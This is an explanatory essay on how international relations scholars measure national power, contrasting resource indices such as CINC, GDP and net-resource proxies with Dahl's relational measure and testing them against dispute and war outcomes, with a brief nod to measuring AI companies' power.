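# Resource-based and relational measures of power in international relations, and what they imply for measuring AI power

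## What are people measuring when they measure power?

In international relations, power usually means the ability of one actor, most often a state, to affect what other actors do. Scholars measure it in two ways. A resource-based measure rates an actor by what it holds, such as people, steel, money or weapons. A relational measure rates an actor by the effect it has, or could have, on the behaviour of a specific other actor. Resource-based measures are older. According to David Baldwin's *Power and International Relations*, eighteenth-century observers already thought they could gauge a state's power by its population, territory, wealth, armies and navies. The relational approach took shape after 1950 in political science, psychology, philosophy, sociology and economics. People who measure the power of AI companies and AI systems face the same choice, and they commonly count resources such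 as computing capacity, money, or access to models and data.

The two kinds of measure can give very different results, and the Vietnam War is the usual example. In 1965, the United States had roughly ten times North Vietnam's population (about 194 million to 19 million) and ten times its troops (about 2.5 million to 256,000), according to *How the Weak Win Wars*. The economic gap was even wider. The United States produced a quarter of the world's output in 1955 and Vietnam about 0.3 percent, according to *The Economics of the Vietnam War*. These comparisons are crude because they leave out South Vietnam's army on one side and Soviet and Chinese supplies on the other, but no plausible correction makes North Vietnam the favourite. Yet North Vietnamese troops took Saigon in 1975, ending the state the United States had fought to preserve.

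The United States did use its resources in Vietnam. *On Strategy*, Colonel Harry Summers's study for the US Army War College, describes an army that moved almost a million soldiers a year in and out of the country and won engagement after engagement. In Hanoi in April 1975, Summers told a North Vietnamese colonel that the North had never defeated the Americans on the battlefield. The colonel replied that this might be true but was "also irrelevant".

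Summers, in *Lessons*, also recorded a joke that went round the Army late in the war. Pentagon officials feed a computer the population, national product, manufacturing capacity and armed forces of the United States and North Vietnam, and ask when the United States will win. It answers, "You won in 1964!" Nextgov's *The Computer That Predicted the U.S. Would Win the Vietnam War* (2017) makes clear that the story is apocryphal. The closest real counterpart is a *Wall Street Journal* item of October 1967, which reported that US strategists wanted a "victory index", a single statistic covering infiltration, casualties, recruiting, pacified hamlets and cleared roads. Senior intelligence officials had failed to construct one and had orders to keep trying.

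### Resources, relational power and achieved control

The disagreement is easier to understand if we separate three things that "power" can mean. A power resource is anything an actor holds that could help it influence others. Relational power is an actor's capacity to change a particular behaviour of another particular actor, including how far it could change that behaviour and what it would have to give up to do so. Achieved control consists of outcomes that an actor has brought about and that would not otherwise have happened. Achieved control is evidence of power, sometimes very good evidence, but an actor can have a capacity that it never uses, or use it and fail through bad luck.

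In Vietnam, the United States' resources were its troops and economic output. The relational power that mattered most was the chance that American action would make the leaders in Hanoi give up on unifying the country under their rule. The United States achieved some control, since the government in Saigon might well have fallen sooner without American troops, but it did not get the lasting result it wanted. In *Power Analysis and World Politics* (1979), Baldwin calls the failure of resource-rich actors to get the results their resources seemed to promise "the paradox of unrealized power". Its causes are disputed, but large resources are compatible with a modest capacity to influence one stubborn opponent and a poor outcome.

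Whether something counts as a power resource depends on the relation between the parties. Guzzini (2010), in *Power analysis*, gives the example of a gun pointed at someone who wants to die. The holder has no power over that person, because the victim doesn't want to avoid being shot. An analyst who counts guns without knowing anything about the people facing them therefore can't tell how much those people will obey.

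### Dahl's measure

The best-known relational measure comes from the political scientist Robert Dahl's *The Concept of Power* (1957), which starts from the intuition that A has power over B to the extent that A can "get B to do something that B would not otherwise do". Dahl asked readers to imagine a man on a street corner who commands all drivers to keep to the right. They all do, but nobody would say he has power over traffic, because the drivers would have kept right anyway. A policeman does have such power if he gets drivers to turn at a junction where most of them normally go straight.

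Dahl turned the intuition into a subtraction. Let p1 be the probability that B does x if A acts, and p2 the probability that B does x if A does not act. The amount of A's power over B, which Dahl labelled M after the German *Macht*, is:

M = p1 − p2

Suppose a large state wants a smaller neighbour to close its ports to a third country's warships. If the large state threatens to restrict trade, the chance that the neighbour closes the ports is 0.7. Without the threat, the chance is still 0.2, because the neighbour has its own quarrel with the third country. M is then 0.7 − 0.2 = 0.5.

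If the large state makes its threat and the neighbour closes its ports, the threat may not be the reason. The neighbour closes them with probability 0.7 after a threat and 0.2 without one. Assuming the threat never prevents a closure that would otherwise have happened, two in every seven closures that follow a threat would have happened anyway. If the probability without a threat were also 0.7, the neighbour would comply just as often, but M, the difference between the two probabilities, would be zero. Compliance alone is therefore not evidence of power. People almost always do what the man on the street corner commands, but they would almost always do it without him, so p1 and p2 are both close to 1.

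Dahl's measure, M, runs from 1, where B always complies when A acts and never does otherwise, down to −1. It is negative when A's action makes B less likely to comply. Dahl imagined a father whose son always goes swimming when asked to mow the lawn, but would otherwise have stayed at home. A great power has the same problem when its public demands make a smaller government less willing to comply. M also does not depend on what A intended, which matters for states. Baldwin's example is the US Federal Reserve, which usually raises interest rates to affect the American economy but also affects economies around the world by doing so.

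Dahl added two conditions that an investigator can check. A's action must come before B's response, and there must be some connection between them. In his example, a company president announces new policies and his top officials comply immediately, but an investigation finds that the head of sales had suggested every policy to him beforehand.

The difficulty is estimating p2, the probability that B would have acted the same way without A's intervention. Nobody can observe the same government both with and without a threat on the same day, so the analyst has to estimate p2 from other cases or from knowledge of B. Dahl faced this problem when he and two colleagues ranked thirty-four US senators by their influence on Senate votes between 1946 and 1954. They had no systematic record of what each senator did before a vote, so they used the vote itself instead. A senator who took no position, guessed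 which way the majority would go and voted with it would therefore rank at the top without influencing anyone. Dahl called this the problem of the chameleon. The same problem arises with a small state that always sides with the winner.

A deeper objection concerns how B's preferences were formed. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz, who criticized Dahl's later work on city politics, pointed out that an actor can also win by keeping an issue off the agenda. Steven Lukes went further and argued that A can shape B's preferences. Baldwin replies that these cases still fit the basic idea of A affecting B, and he seems right about the definition. But the objection is a more serious problem for measurement. If A spent twenty years persuading B's officials to adopt its view of trade, B now does what A wants without being asked. The baseline p2 is high, so M for any new request is close to zero, and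 the measure misses what may be A's most effective influence. An analyst can recover it only by starting the analysis earlier and asking what B would have wanted without those twenty years of persuasion.

### Scope, domain, weight, means and cost

Each value of M describes one action by A and one response by B. To describe an actor's power more fully, Baldwin lists several dimensions on which it can vary, and an actor may gain on one while losing on another.

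Scope is the aspect of B's behaviour that A affects. Baldwin suggests that Japan may have more influence on economic issues than on military ones, and North Korea the reverse. In the senators' ranking, Warren Magnuson tied for the highest place on foreign policy but was near the bottom on tax and economic policy, while Harry Byrd was near the top on tax and near the bottom on foreign policy. The chameleon problem makes their exact places uncertain, but a single ranking of "powerful senators" would have hidden the difference. Scope also explains the exchange in Hanoi, since the Americans had great power over who held the field after a battle but much less over what the government in Hanoi would settle for.

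Domain is the set of actors whom A can influence. Russia's domain is smaller than the Soviet Union's was. In policy writing, however, "domain" often means an issue area, which is closer to what Baldwin calls scope.

Weight is the probability that A can affect B's behaviour. Baldwin compares a country with a 30 percent chance of getting its way in trade talks with one that has a 90 percent chance, and calls the second more powerful, other things being equal. When other things are not equal, the ranking by M can reverse. If the 90 percent country's partners would have agreed in 85 percent of cases anyway, its M is 0.05. If the 30 percent country's partners would never have agreed unprompted, its M is 0.30.

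Means are the instruments A uses to influence B. Baldwin sorts them into symbolic (appeals to norms, information, propaganda), economic, military and diplomatic means. Dahl separates means from the base, which is the stock of resources behind them. A president's veto is part of the base, and the threat to use it is a means. In Dahl's account, the base is inert until someone uses it.

The cost of power includes both what A gives up to exert influence and what B gives up by complying. M accounts for neither, so a state that gets its way with a telephone call could have the same M as one that needs a five-year war. Some theorists therefore attribute more power to an actor who gives up less to exert the same influence. Some also count the ability to inflict heavy losses on B for refusing, even if B continues to refuse. By that standard, the United States had a great deal of power over North Vietnam,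 whose forces suffered terrible losses.

There is no agreed way to add these dimensions up. Dahl could get ten students to turn up for a Friday afternoon examination they would rather have skipped, and the New Haven police could stop about half the drivers who parked near his office from overstaying the limit. He thought one could not say who had more power unless one was willing to treat the two relationships as comparable. Money lets a buyer compare a car with a haircut, but politics has no such unit. Anyone who builds a single score of national power therefore has to choose the weights. The Composite Index of National Capability (CINC), for example, averages a country's share of the world total on six material indicators, which weights them equally.

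### Two ways to mistake something else for power

*Methods of National Power Analysis* (Kitchen 2026), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, draws on the political theorist Peter Morriss to describe two common errors. The exercise fallacy is to confuse power with its successful exercise, and so to assume that whoever won must have been more powerful. The vehicle fallacy is to confuse power with the thing that produces it, and so to assume that whoever has more tanks must be more powerful. Kitchen illustrates the vehicle fallacy with a bottle of whisky, which can make someone drunk, but only if somebody drinks it, and how drunk they get depends on the drinker and the company.

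Dahl's arithmetic shows why the exercise fallacy is a mistake. With p1 at 0.7, the neighbour in the example above refuses three times in ten, so one refusal does not show that the threat was empty. Kitchen applies the same reasoning to Vietnam, writing that few people would conclude from the American failure that the United States was less powerful than North Vietnam in the 1960s, even in that particular relationship. His argument is persuasive about the two countries' power in general but less so about their power in that relationship. If the power in question is the power to make Hanoi abandon unification, then years of bombing, ground war and negotiation amount to many attempts, and their repeated failure is some evidence that the capacity was small. Guzzini makes a related complaint about those who blame the defeat on a lack of American will, because that explanation fits any outcome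 and so can never be shown to be wrong.

Keith Dowding argues that the vehicle fallacy is not always a fallacy and that much depends on how one measures the resources. His argument might apply to air power. A raw count of aircraft is weak evidence of who would control the sky, but comparing the aircraft within range of a particular coast with the other side's air defences comes close to a relational measure.

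### What the measure is for

Whether counting resources is a mistake depends on the purpose. A scholar who wants to forecast wars across two centuries needs a figure that exists for every country and every year and does not already contain the result of the war. Population and steel output meet both requirements, but nobody can estimate p1 and p2 for every pair of governments since 1816. The scholar can also accept somewhat arbitrary weights, provided that the index tracks outcomes on average. Kitchen accepts aggregate power as a useful baseline for this kind of theory-building but objects that policymakers use it for a different purpose.

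A defence planner needs to know what another billion would allow the country to do, to whom, and at what risk, and total spending is a poor guide to that. Kitchen points out that cost overruns, rising veterans' pensions and corruption in procurement all raise spending without adding capability, while current spending leaves out weapons bought years ago. A planner who relies on a figure may also start trying to improve the figure rather than the country's capability. During the Vietnam War, Robert McNamara's Pentagon used enemy body counts and kill ratios as key measures of performance. The Hamlet Evaluation System surveyed 12,000 villages and produced some 90,000 pages a month, and Nextgov describes the pressure on people gathering such data to report favourable results. Both were attempts to measure effects rather than holdings, so measuring results does not by itself prevent this problem.

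People who write treaties and regulations usually need a measure they can apply before anyone has exercised the power that worries them, so they cannot rely on achieved control. They also need a quantity that an inspector can verify and a court can recognise, which rules out most estimates of M and leaves things one can count, such as warships or warheads. They then depend on what Kitchen calls a causal theory of power, an account of how well the counted quantity captures the resource, and of what effects that resource is likely to produce, under what conditions and at what cost. If the theory is wrong, a state can comply fully with the limit and still keep the capacity that the limit was supposed to restrain.

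## How do indices turn a country's resources into one number?

People have combined resources into a single score in many ways. Karl Höhn, who collected formulas for national power, counted 69 frameworks dating from 1936 to 2010.

The index that researchers on war use most is CINC. J. David Singer, Stuart Bremer and John Stuckey introduced it in 1972 while working for the Correlates of War Project, which compiles data on states and wars since 1816. According to *The Balance of Power and War*, an online textbook chapter, it is hard to find a conflict study that doesn't use CINC.

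### Six shares and an average

CINC uses total and urban population to measure demographic strength, iron and steel production and energy consumption to measure industrial strength, and military spending and personnel to measure military strength. The latest release, described in the Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, came out in February 2026 and covers 1816 to 2022.

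The Correlates of War Project's *National Material Capabilities (NMC) Data Documentation* (2017) gives the steps. For each year, add up each indicator across all states to get a world total. Divide each state's figure by that total to get its share. Then average the state's six shares:

CINC = (sum of the six shares) / 6

The index averages a state's shares of the world total on six components. A state with 300,000 of the world's 20 million soldiers has a personnel share of 0.015. In the codebook's example, a state's six shares are 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03, 0.03 and 0.076, which average 0.031, or 3.1 percent of the world's material capabilities. The largest share accounts for about 40 percent of that score. If it were missing, the project would average the other five and the state would score 0.022. Missing data affects the older entries more, though 83 percent of all yearly entries have all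 six components.

A correction to Russia's score shows the same arithmetic with real data. A typing error had put Russia's military personnel for 2000 at 15.2 million instead of about 1 million, and fixing it cut Russia's score from 0.11 to 0.05. The score is the average of six shares, and the other five had not changed, so a drop of 0.06 means that Russia's share of the world's soldiers had been too high by about 36 percentage points (between 30 and 42, given the rounding).

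The United States holds the highest score on record, for 1945, according to peacesciencer's *cow_nmc*, a help page for a software package that conflict researchers use. More recently, China has been ahead. Its 2007 score was 0.199, about 40 percent higher than the United States' 0.142, according to Wikipedia's *Composite Index of National Capability*. Steel accounts for much of China's lead. A country that makes half the world's steel, as China now does, gets 0.083 from steel alone, more than half of the American score for 2007.

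### What the indicators leave out

Singer and his colleagues needed indicators that meant roughly the same thing in 1816 as in the late twentieth century, and in Belgium as in Ethiopia, which is why the list includes steel but not semiconductors. Even so, some definitions have changed. Until 2001 the urban population meant people in cities of at least 100,000, but since 2002 the threshold has been 300,000. That change alone reduced the measured urban population of countries with many mid-sized towns.

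Military personnel are troops under the national government's command who are ready for combat against foreign enemies on 1 January. The definition excludes reserves and, according to Our World in Data's *Military personnel* (2026), which reproduces the project's notes, usually gendarmes and frontier guards too. The project excludes these forces even where a country has no others, as in Switzerland, so a count of zero can understate a country's ability to defend itself.

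The project also left out location and terrain. Its codebook accepts that both affect what a country can do, but calls them "too dyad-specific", meaning that they describe the relationship between two particular countries. An island, for example, is much harder for a land power to invade than for a naval power. A single score for each country cannot reflect this difference, so the project knowingly gave up some relational information to get a number for every state and year.

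CINC leaves out political institutions, the legitimacy of the government and the competence of its security officials because its builders saw these as affecting how efficiently a state uses its capabilities, not as capabilities themselves. The codebook defines power as "the ability of a nation to exercise and resist influence" and says that material capabilities are only one of the things it depends on. It also says that the aim was not to build the best predictor of success in diplomacy, crisis or war. Many people who use CINC as a measure of power are less careful about these distinctions.

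### The problem of weights

Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Power of Nations*, trace the justification for CINC's equal weights to a 1982 work by Melvin Small and Singer, who found that changing the weights made no meaningful difference. They also cite Charles Doran's finding that adding nuclear weapons as a seventh component barely changed the results. This second finding is probably an effect of averaging, since one new indicator in seven cannot move most scores very far. It is hard to accept as a finding about power, because nuclear weapons plainly change what one state can do to another.

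Weights matter little when one country has more of everything. Large countries usually do have more of most things, which is why the Small and Singer result is plausible across thousands of pairs of states. But weights can decide the ranking of two rivals whose strengths differ. Consider two invented countries, with their shares of the world total in percent:

| | Populous steelmaker | Big military spender |
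|---|---|---|
| Total population | 20 | 5 |
| Urban population | 18 | 9 |
| Iron and steel | 30 | 8 |
| Energy | 20 | 21 |
| Military personnel | 12 | 7 |
| Military spending | 8 | 40 |
| Equal-weight average | 18 | 15 |

The steelmaker scores higher when all six indicators have an equal weight of about 0.17. If military spending gets more weight and the other five indicators split the rest equally, the two countries tie when spending has a weight of about 0.24, and the big spender leads above that. No theory of power is precise enough to show that 0.17 is right and 0.25 is wrong.

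CINC also gives every country's resources the same weight, counting every soldier equally and every tonne of steel equally, whoever has them. The codebook calls this assumption "sometimes questionable" and says that the project was not ready to weight countries differently. According to the international relations blog Duck of Minerva, the political scientist Phil Arena argued that CINC gives too much weight to raw materials and doesn't adjust for the quality of armed forces, and that few observers would accept its ranking of China above the United States.

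Adding up the shares also assumes that resources are largely fungible. A state that loses a tenth of the world's soldiers and gains a tenth of the world's steel output keeps the same score. That might be reasonable for a long war, in which the state has years to turn steel into weapons, but not for a crisis that will be over in three weeks.

A state's share of world resources also depends on which other states exist. Fisunoglu and colleagues, citing work by Kelly Kadera and Gerald Sorokin, note that CINC scores change when states join or leave the international system. This can even reorder the existing states. Suppose there are only two states, and an index averages their shares of people and steel. One has 60 percent of the people and 40 percent of the steel, and the other has the reverse, so both score 0.50. Then a colony with no steel and as many people as both states combined becomes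 independent. The original states' population shares halve to 0.30 and 0.20, while their steel shares stay the same. The populous state now scores 0.35 and the steelmaking state 0.40, though neither has gained or lost any people or steel.

### Putting will into the formula

Ray Cline, a former deputy director of the CIA, thought an index had to include some of what Singer and his colleagues had left out. His formula, published in 1975, was:

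Power = (C + E + M) × (S + W)

Cline awarded each country points for three material factors: "critical mass" (population and territory), economic capability and military capability. He then multiplied those points by his ratings of the country's strategic purpose and its will to pursue a national strategy.

In the 1975 results, the United States scored 35 (50 material points times a multiplier of 0.7) and the Soviet Union scored 67.5 (45 points times 1.5). The Soviet Union had fewer resources but scored nearly twice as high, entirely because the judge rated its resolve higher. Since S and W multiply everything else, a small change in the judge's estimate of national will moves the score as much as a large change in the economy.

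Cline was right that resources do little for a government that won't use them. But his formula gives each country a single score for purpose and will across all issues and opponents, even though a government can be determined to defend its own border and indifferent to a distant one. Baldwin included the formula in his criticism of resource-based measures.

Fisunoglu and colleagues keep the multiplier but try to estimate it from data. They multiply gross domestic product (GDP) by a political capacity score between 0 and 1, called absolute political extraction. To calculate this score, they estimate the most tax a country could raise, given its mining, farming, exports, education and workforce, and compare this with what it does raise. The method also accounts for taxes being harder to raise when they are already high. Guatemala, for example, could go from 10 to 15 percent of GDP more easily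 than Belgium could go from 45 to 50. They then multiply the adjusted GDP by a measure of well-being based on life expectancy.

This measure is a clear improvement on one man's rating of national will because other people can check the numbers. It still assumes that a government good at collecting taxes is equally good at getting its way abroad. The justification for including life expectancy is also fairly thin, given how much a country's score depends on it.

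### From gross output to what is left over

GDP is the simplest alternative to CINC. A. F. K. Organski proposed national output as an indicator of power in 1958, arguing that power depends on a population's ability to produce resources. He and Jacek Kugler later argued that money is fungible, so leaders can turn civilian output into military strength when they feel threatened. They stated this assumption openly, so critics can test it. For example, a country with a large tourist industry cannot convert its hotels to military production within a year.

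GDP weights goods and services by price, so one that costs twice as much counts twice as much. The analyst doesn't have to choose the weights but does have to choose which prices to use, and that choice can change the ranking of countries. Goods and services are often cheaper in poorer countries, so economists often convert output at purchasing power parity, which values it at common international prices. Fisunoglu and colleagues find that China overtook the United States around 2015 on this measure. Without the adjustment, China's GDP was still smaller when they wrote in 2021. The adjusted figure is probably the better guide when a government is paying its own soldiers, and the unadjusted figure when it is buying foreign jet engines.

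Both versions count output that a government can't use for other purposes because its people need it to live. Michael Beckley, in *The Power of Nations* (2018), therefore argues that analysts should look at net resources, which he calculates by subtracting three kinds of cost. Production costs are what a country uses up in generating its wealth, including the damage it does in the process. Welfare costs are what it spends on keeping its people fed, healthy and educated. Security costs are what it spends on keeping order at home and protecting its citizens. After these costs are subtracted, a very populous country can have very little left even if its economy is huge.

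Nobody has reliable figures for those costs for every state over two centuries, so Beckley uses a proxy:

Net resources ≈ GDP × GDP per person

Therese Anders, Christopher Fariss and Jonathan Markowitz proposed a more direct subtraction in 2020. Their measure, surplus domestic product, is GDP minus the cost of keeping the population alive, which they set at $3 per person per day, or $1,095 a year. The remainder is what a government could in principle spend on its army or on anything else.

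The table applies all three measures to two invented countries, one large and poor and the other small and rich.

| | Large poor country | Small rich country | Rich country's score ÷ poor country's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 1 billion | 50 million | |
| GDP per person | $2,000 | $30,000 | |
| GDP | $2 trillion | $1.5 trillion | 0.75 |
| Surplus domestic product | $0.9 trillion | $1.4 trillion | 1.6 |
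| GDP × GDP per person | 4 × 10¹⁵ | 45 × 10¹⁵ | 11 |

The large country's GDP is a third higher than the small country's. Subtracting subsistence removes more than half of the large country's output but less than 4 percent of the small country's, which puts the small country ahead. Beckley's proxy also puts the small country ahead, by a much larger margin.

The two net measures also contain weights. In surplus domestic product, the weight is the $3 a day. If it were below about $1.44, the large poor country would still be ahead. Beckley gives total output and output per person equal weight by multiplying them, but he could have given output per person less influence by raising it to a power below one. In this example the small rich country would still win with any exponent above roughly 0.11, so the reversal does not depend much on his choice. The size of the gap does depend on it, so the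 elevenfold gap in the proxy does not show that the rich country has eleven times as much to spend.

Output per person is also an imperfect guide to low costs, because rich countries run expensive pension and health systems that the proxy never subtracts. Fisunoglu and colleagues object to surplus domestic product because they doubt that poor societies are unable to mobilize their people. They point out that North Vietnam was far poorer than South Vietnam and mobilized very effectively. Their objection applies even more strongly to Beckley's proxy, which penalizes poverty more heavily.

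Anders and her colleagues could fairly reply that a surplus is only what a government can spend without starving anyone, and that some governments will accept hunger. But then the surplus depends partly on how much a government will ask its people to suffer, which is close to what Cline was trying to capture with W.

Subtracting subsistence income changes little for today's great powers. At an income of $20,000 per person, the $1,095 subtracted is only about 5 percent. Fisunoglu and colleagues find that surplus domestic product gives much the same order as GDP, though India's rise looks slower because so many Indians are still poor. The subtraction matters more for comparisons with the nineteenth century, when most people in most countries lived close to subsistence.

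### Counting only military power

Mark Souva's measure of material military power, which covers 1865 to 2019, has the narrower purpose of rating states by their military means. It accounts for the quality of their weapons as well as the quantity, which answers part of Arena's criticism of CINC. It also needs a weaker assumption about fungibility, because an analyst who counts tanks does not have to assume that the state can turn its steel into them.

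Any single score for military power still has to let strength on land offset weakness at sea, at a rate its designers choose. This is harmless when comparing two neighbours with similar armed forces, but misleading when a land power wants to invade an island. The score also covers only material resources, as its name indicates. *Measuring National Power*, a RAND report written for American intelligence analysts, warned that visible military indicators give an important but incomplete and perhaps misleading picture of a country's power.

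### When did China overtake the United States?

Estimates of when China overtakes the United States span nearly half a century, depending largely on the index used. China moved ahead in 1995 on CINC and around 2015 on GDP at purchasing power parity, with a similar date on surplus domestic product. On GDP weighted by political capacity, China was approaching parity around 2019. Most forecasts in *Measuring and Forecasting the Rise of China* (Moyer, Meisel and Matthews 2022) put the change in the early 2040s.

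This seems to conflict with the advice in *The Balance of Power and War* that the measures all correlate strongly, so choosing one over another is unlikely to make a massive difference to a study. Both can be true. The measures all rank the United States above Uruguay, and most pairs of states are nearly as easy to rank. They differ on close rivals, which are the cases that governments worry about.

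Fisunoglu and colleagues reject CINC partly because few people would argue that China overtook the United States in 1995, as CINC implies, and partly because it greatly overstated the strength of the Soviet Union before 1990. The Soviet error arises because two of CINC's six indicators are military, so a state that spends an unsustainable share of its economy on its army gets a higher score. Their evidence on China is weaker because it checks the index against what informed observers already believed. Those observers presumably relied on things such as alliances, technology and the record of American influence, which an index based on measures like steel output and troop numbers leaves out. An index that passed this test would only reproduce what we already thought. The results of wars and disputes are a better test because they do not depend on anyone's opinion of who was stronger.

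## How well do resource indices predict who wins?

Researchers test a resource index by taking a list of past contests, using the index to identify the stronger side in each, and checking how often that side won. The usual list is the Correlates of War Project's record of militarized disputes, which are cases since 1816 in which one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. Some became wars, but many were as minor as the seizure of a fishing boat.

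To compare the two sides, most researchers use the capability ratio, which is one state's share of the pair's combined CINC score:

capability ratio = CINC of A / (CINC of A + CINC of B)

The ratio is 0.5 when the two states are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. On the 2007 scores, the United States' ratio against China was 0.142 / (0.142 + 0.199), or about 0.42.

Carroll and Kenkel (2019), in *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, found that this ratio is "barely better than random guessing" at predicting how militarized disputes end. They used the same underlying data to build the Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score, which they report predicts the outcomes roughly ten times better.

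### What the average throws away

According to *The Balance of Power and War*, Carroll and Kenkel treated each component of CINC as a separate predictor of victory. They used an ensemble learner, which combines the predictions of several statistical models. For any two states A and B, the DOE score is the estimated probability that A wins if they fight.

CINC averages each state's six indicators, and the capability ratio combines the two states' averages into one number, so the twelve original figures can't be recovered from it. Suppose one state has 2 percent of the world total on every indicator. Another has 5 percent of the population, 3 percent of the urban population, 2.5 percent of the soldiers, 1 percent of the energy use, 0.5 percent of the military spending and no steel industry. Both score 0.02, so the ratio is 0.5 and the contest looks even. But the first state probably has the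 stronger army, since it spends four times as much on its military and can make its own steel. A model that uses all twelve figures can account for any advantage such states have had in past disputes.

The ratio also leaves out the states' absolute capabilities. It is 0.5 for two great powers that each have 15 percent of world capabilities, and also for two small states that each have 0.05 percent. The small states may be unable to do each other much harm, in which case their disputes would more often end with nothing settled.

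So averaging the raw indicators loses information, though it is less clear what that information is about. The better predictions might come from weighting the indicators differently, or from combining them, if soldiers count for more when their government can afford to equip them. Some of the improvement might also come from recognising disputes likely to end in stalemate, which is useful for prediction but isn't quite the same as knowing who is stronger.

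### Why the richer side can win most contests and still be hard to pick

Beckley's test of his own measure is more favourable to resource indices. He took bilateral wars and disputes from 1816 to 2010 and counted how often the side with more resources won, using GDP, CINC and his proxy for net resources (GDP multiplied by GDP per person). The proxy identified the winner more often than GDP or CINC did, by 8 to 10 percentage points in wars and about 6 in disputes. The side with more resources won 70 to 80 percent of the contests, so even a crude index did better than the 50 percent expected from guessing.

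That seems to conflict with "barely better than random guessing". The difference probably comes mostly from what each test counts. Most militarized disputes end without a clear winner. A success rate leaves these out, but a forecast of how disputes end has to account for them.

Suppose that, in 100 hypothetical disputes, 80 end in stalemate, the stronger side wins 14 and the weaker side wins 6. The stronger side then wins 70 percent of the disputes that have a winner. A forecaster who ignores resources might give every dispute an 80 percent chance of stalemate and each side a 10 percent chance of winning. A forecaster who knows which side is stronger would also put stalemate at 80 percent, but would give the stronger side a 14 percent chance of winning and the weaker side 6 percent.

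A common way to score such forecasts is log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual result. Someone who gave that result a probability of 0.8 loses 0.22 points, and someone who gave it 0.1 loses 2.30. Over the 100 disputes, the first forecaster's average loss is 0.639 and the second's is 0.623, so knowing which side was stronger cut the loss by less than 3 percent. A measure that improved on the first forecast by ten times as much as the capability ratio did would cut the loss by about 26 percent. Roughly three-quarters of the original loss would remain, and most disputes could still be hard to call.

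Beckley's gain also needs some unpacking. Two measures can only have different success rates because of the contests in which they pick different sides. If they disagree in a share d of the contests, and the proxy is right in a share q of those, then:

gain = d × (2q − 1)

If the two measures disagree in 15 percent of wars and the proxy is right in four-fifths of those, the proxy's gain is 0.15 × (0.8 − 0.2), or 9 percentage points. The Correlates of War Project lists fewer than a hundred wars between states over those two centuries, and many had more than two participants. In a sample of 60 bilateral wars, 9 points would be about five wars, so a handful of different results could erase the proxy's lead. The gain in disputes is smaller but comes from many more cases, so it is probably more reliable evidence.

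### Germany and Russia, 1891 to 1917

Beckley also examined four long rivalries in which one country looked stronger on gross measures and the other on net resources. One was between Germany and Russia and began in 1891, when Russia was moving towards its alliance with France.

On the eve of the First World War, Russia had about two and a half times Germany's population and a much larger peacetime army. The two economies were about the same size, so the countries were evenly matched by GDP. But Germany's output per person was about two and a half times higher, so Beckley's proxy puts Germany ahead by the same factor. German leaders at the time were impressed by Russia's size, and some feared that its new railways and army expansion would make it too strong to fight within a few years.

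Germany nevertheless repeatedly prevailed over Russia. In 1909 it demanded that Russia accept Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia, and Russia, still recovering from a revolution and its defeat by Japan, gave in. In 1914 Germany sent seven of its eight field armies west, and the one left to hold the east destroyed a Russian army at Tannenberg within the first month of the war. In 1915 German and Austro-Hungarian forces drove the Russians out of Poland. After the revolutions of 1917 Russia's new rulers asked for an armistice, and in the peace treaty of March 1918 they gave up territory that held roughly a third of the empire's people.

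Net resources offer a sensible explanation for Russia's defeat. Russian peasants consumed most of what they grew, and the government could not supply the army it had called up with enough rifles and shells. But the comparison isn't clean, because Russia was also fighting Austria-Hungary and the Ottoman Empire, while Germany was also fighting France and Britain. An analyst also doesn't need a net measure to get this case right, since steel production is one of CINC's indicators and Germany made more than three times as much steel as Russia. The case is therefore better evidence against counting people and soldiers than against gross measures in general.

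Beckley reasonably looked at rivalries where the measures disagree, because rivalries where they agree can't show which measure predicts better. But there are only four, and each lasted for decades, during which much changed besides the two countries' resources.

### What happens when researchers swap the measure

Most studies of conflict include power only as a control, a variable that researchers hold constant to isolate the effect of something else, such as trade or democracy. A poor measure of power can distort the results of these studies too.

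Beckley re-ran about two dozen published studies with his proxy in place of the original measure. In most of them, the statistical model then fit the data better. Each measure adds one variable to the model, so the better fit did not come from added complexity. However, the comparison was in-sample, meaning that he judged each model on the same cases he had used to fit it.

Carroll and Kenkel did the same with DOE scores in 18 studies of pairs of states. The scores usually improved the fit both in-sample and out-of-sample (on cases the model had not seen). The out-of-sample test is harder to pass because a model that has only fitted the quirks of its data will fail it.

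Carroll and Kenkel also used DOE scores to repeat a 2008 analysis by Reed and colleagues, which asked how the chance of conflict depends jointly on the balance of power between two states and how they divide the benefits of the existing order. The new measure reversed one of the original findings. With DOE scores, the chance of conflict was always highest when the state that benefited less was much stronger. This makes intuitive sense, since a strong state that gets little from the status quo has the most to gain from using force.

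That should make researchers cautious about the advice in *The Balance of Power and War* that choosing one measure over another rarely makes a massive difference. The chapter adds that anyone whose results do depend on the measure should say so. Its own example shows that findings can also change with the question asked, even when the measure stays the same. Using CINC ratios for 1816 to 2014, it finds that the stronger state in a pair is more likely to start a confrontation, but that unequal pairs have fewer confrontations. The chapter treats these results as contradictory, one favouring the theory that a balance of power keeps the peace and the other favouring its main rival. Both could be true, however, if unequal pairs rarely have confrontations and the stronger state usually starts the ones they do have.

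### The contests that never happened

Every test described so far uses contests that took place. States decide whether to enter a contest partly based on their chances of winning, which creates a distortion called a selection effect.

Suppose a hundred weak states are each in a quarrel with a neighbour that has far more resources. In ninety cases the weak state would have a 10 percent chance of winning a fight. In the other ten, the neighbour's army is tied down elsewhere and the weak state's chance is 60 percent. If all hundred fought, the weak states would win about fifteen times, and an index that always picked the side with more resources would be right in about 85 percent of cases. Now suppose the weak states give way in the ninety cases and fight only in the ten. Researchers who study only the fights would see the weak states win about six of ten, so the index would seem to do worse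 than a coin toss, even though the side with more resources prevailed in about 94 of the hundred quarrels.

The ninety quiet concessions may never appear in a list of disputes, so a test that uses only fights leaves them out, even though they could be cases of considerable power in Dahl's terms. This is probably the best defence of resource indices' poor record, although nobody can tell from the fights alone how many such concessions there were.

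Selection can also make an index look more predictive than it is. If strong states attack only when victory is nearly certain, the richer side will win more of the recorded fights than it would in a random set. In the confrontation data, states don't seem to select their targets very strongly by resources. In the chapter's estimates, doubling a state's CINC ratio against another raises the odds that it starts a confrontation by about 6 percent, while being neighbours, or separated only by a short stretch of water, multiplies the odds by about 23. These estimates would miss states that choose targets by something CINC doesn't record, such as a rival's distracted army.

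CINC does not account for distance. *Power, Parity, and Place* (2025), an article on when disputes begin, argues that this omission misses how relative power works, because a state's power declines with distance from home (the loss-of-strength gradient).

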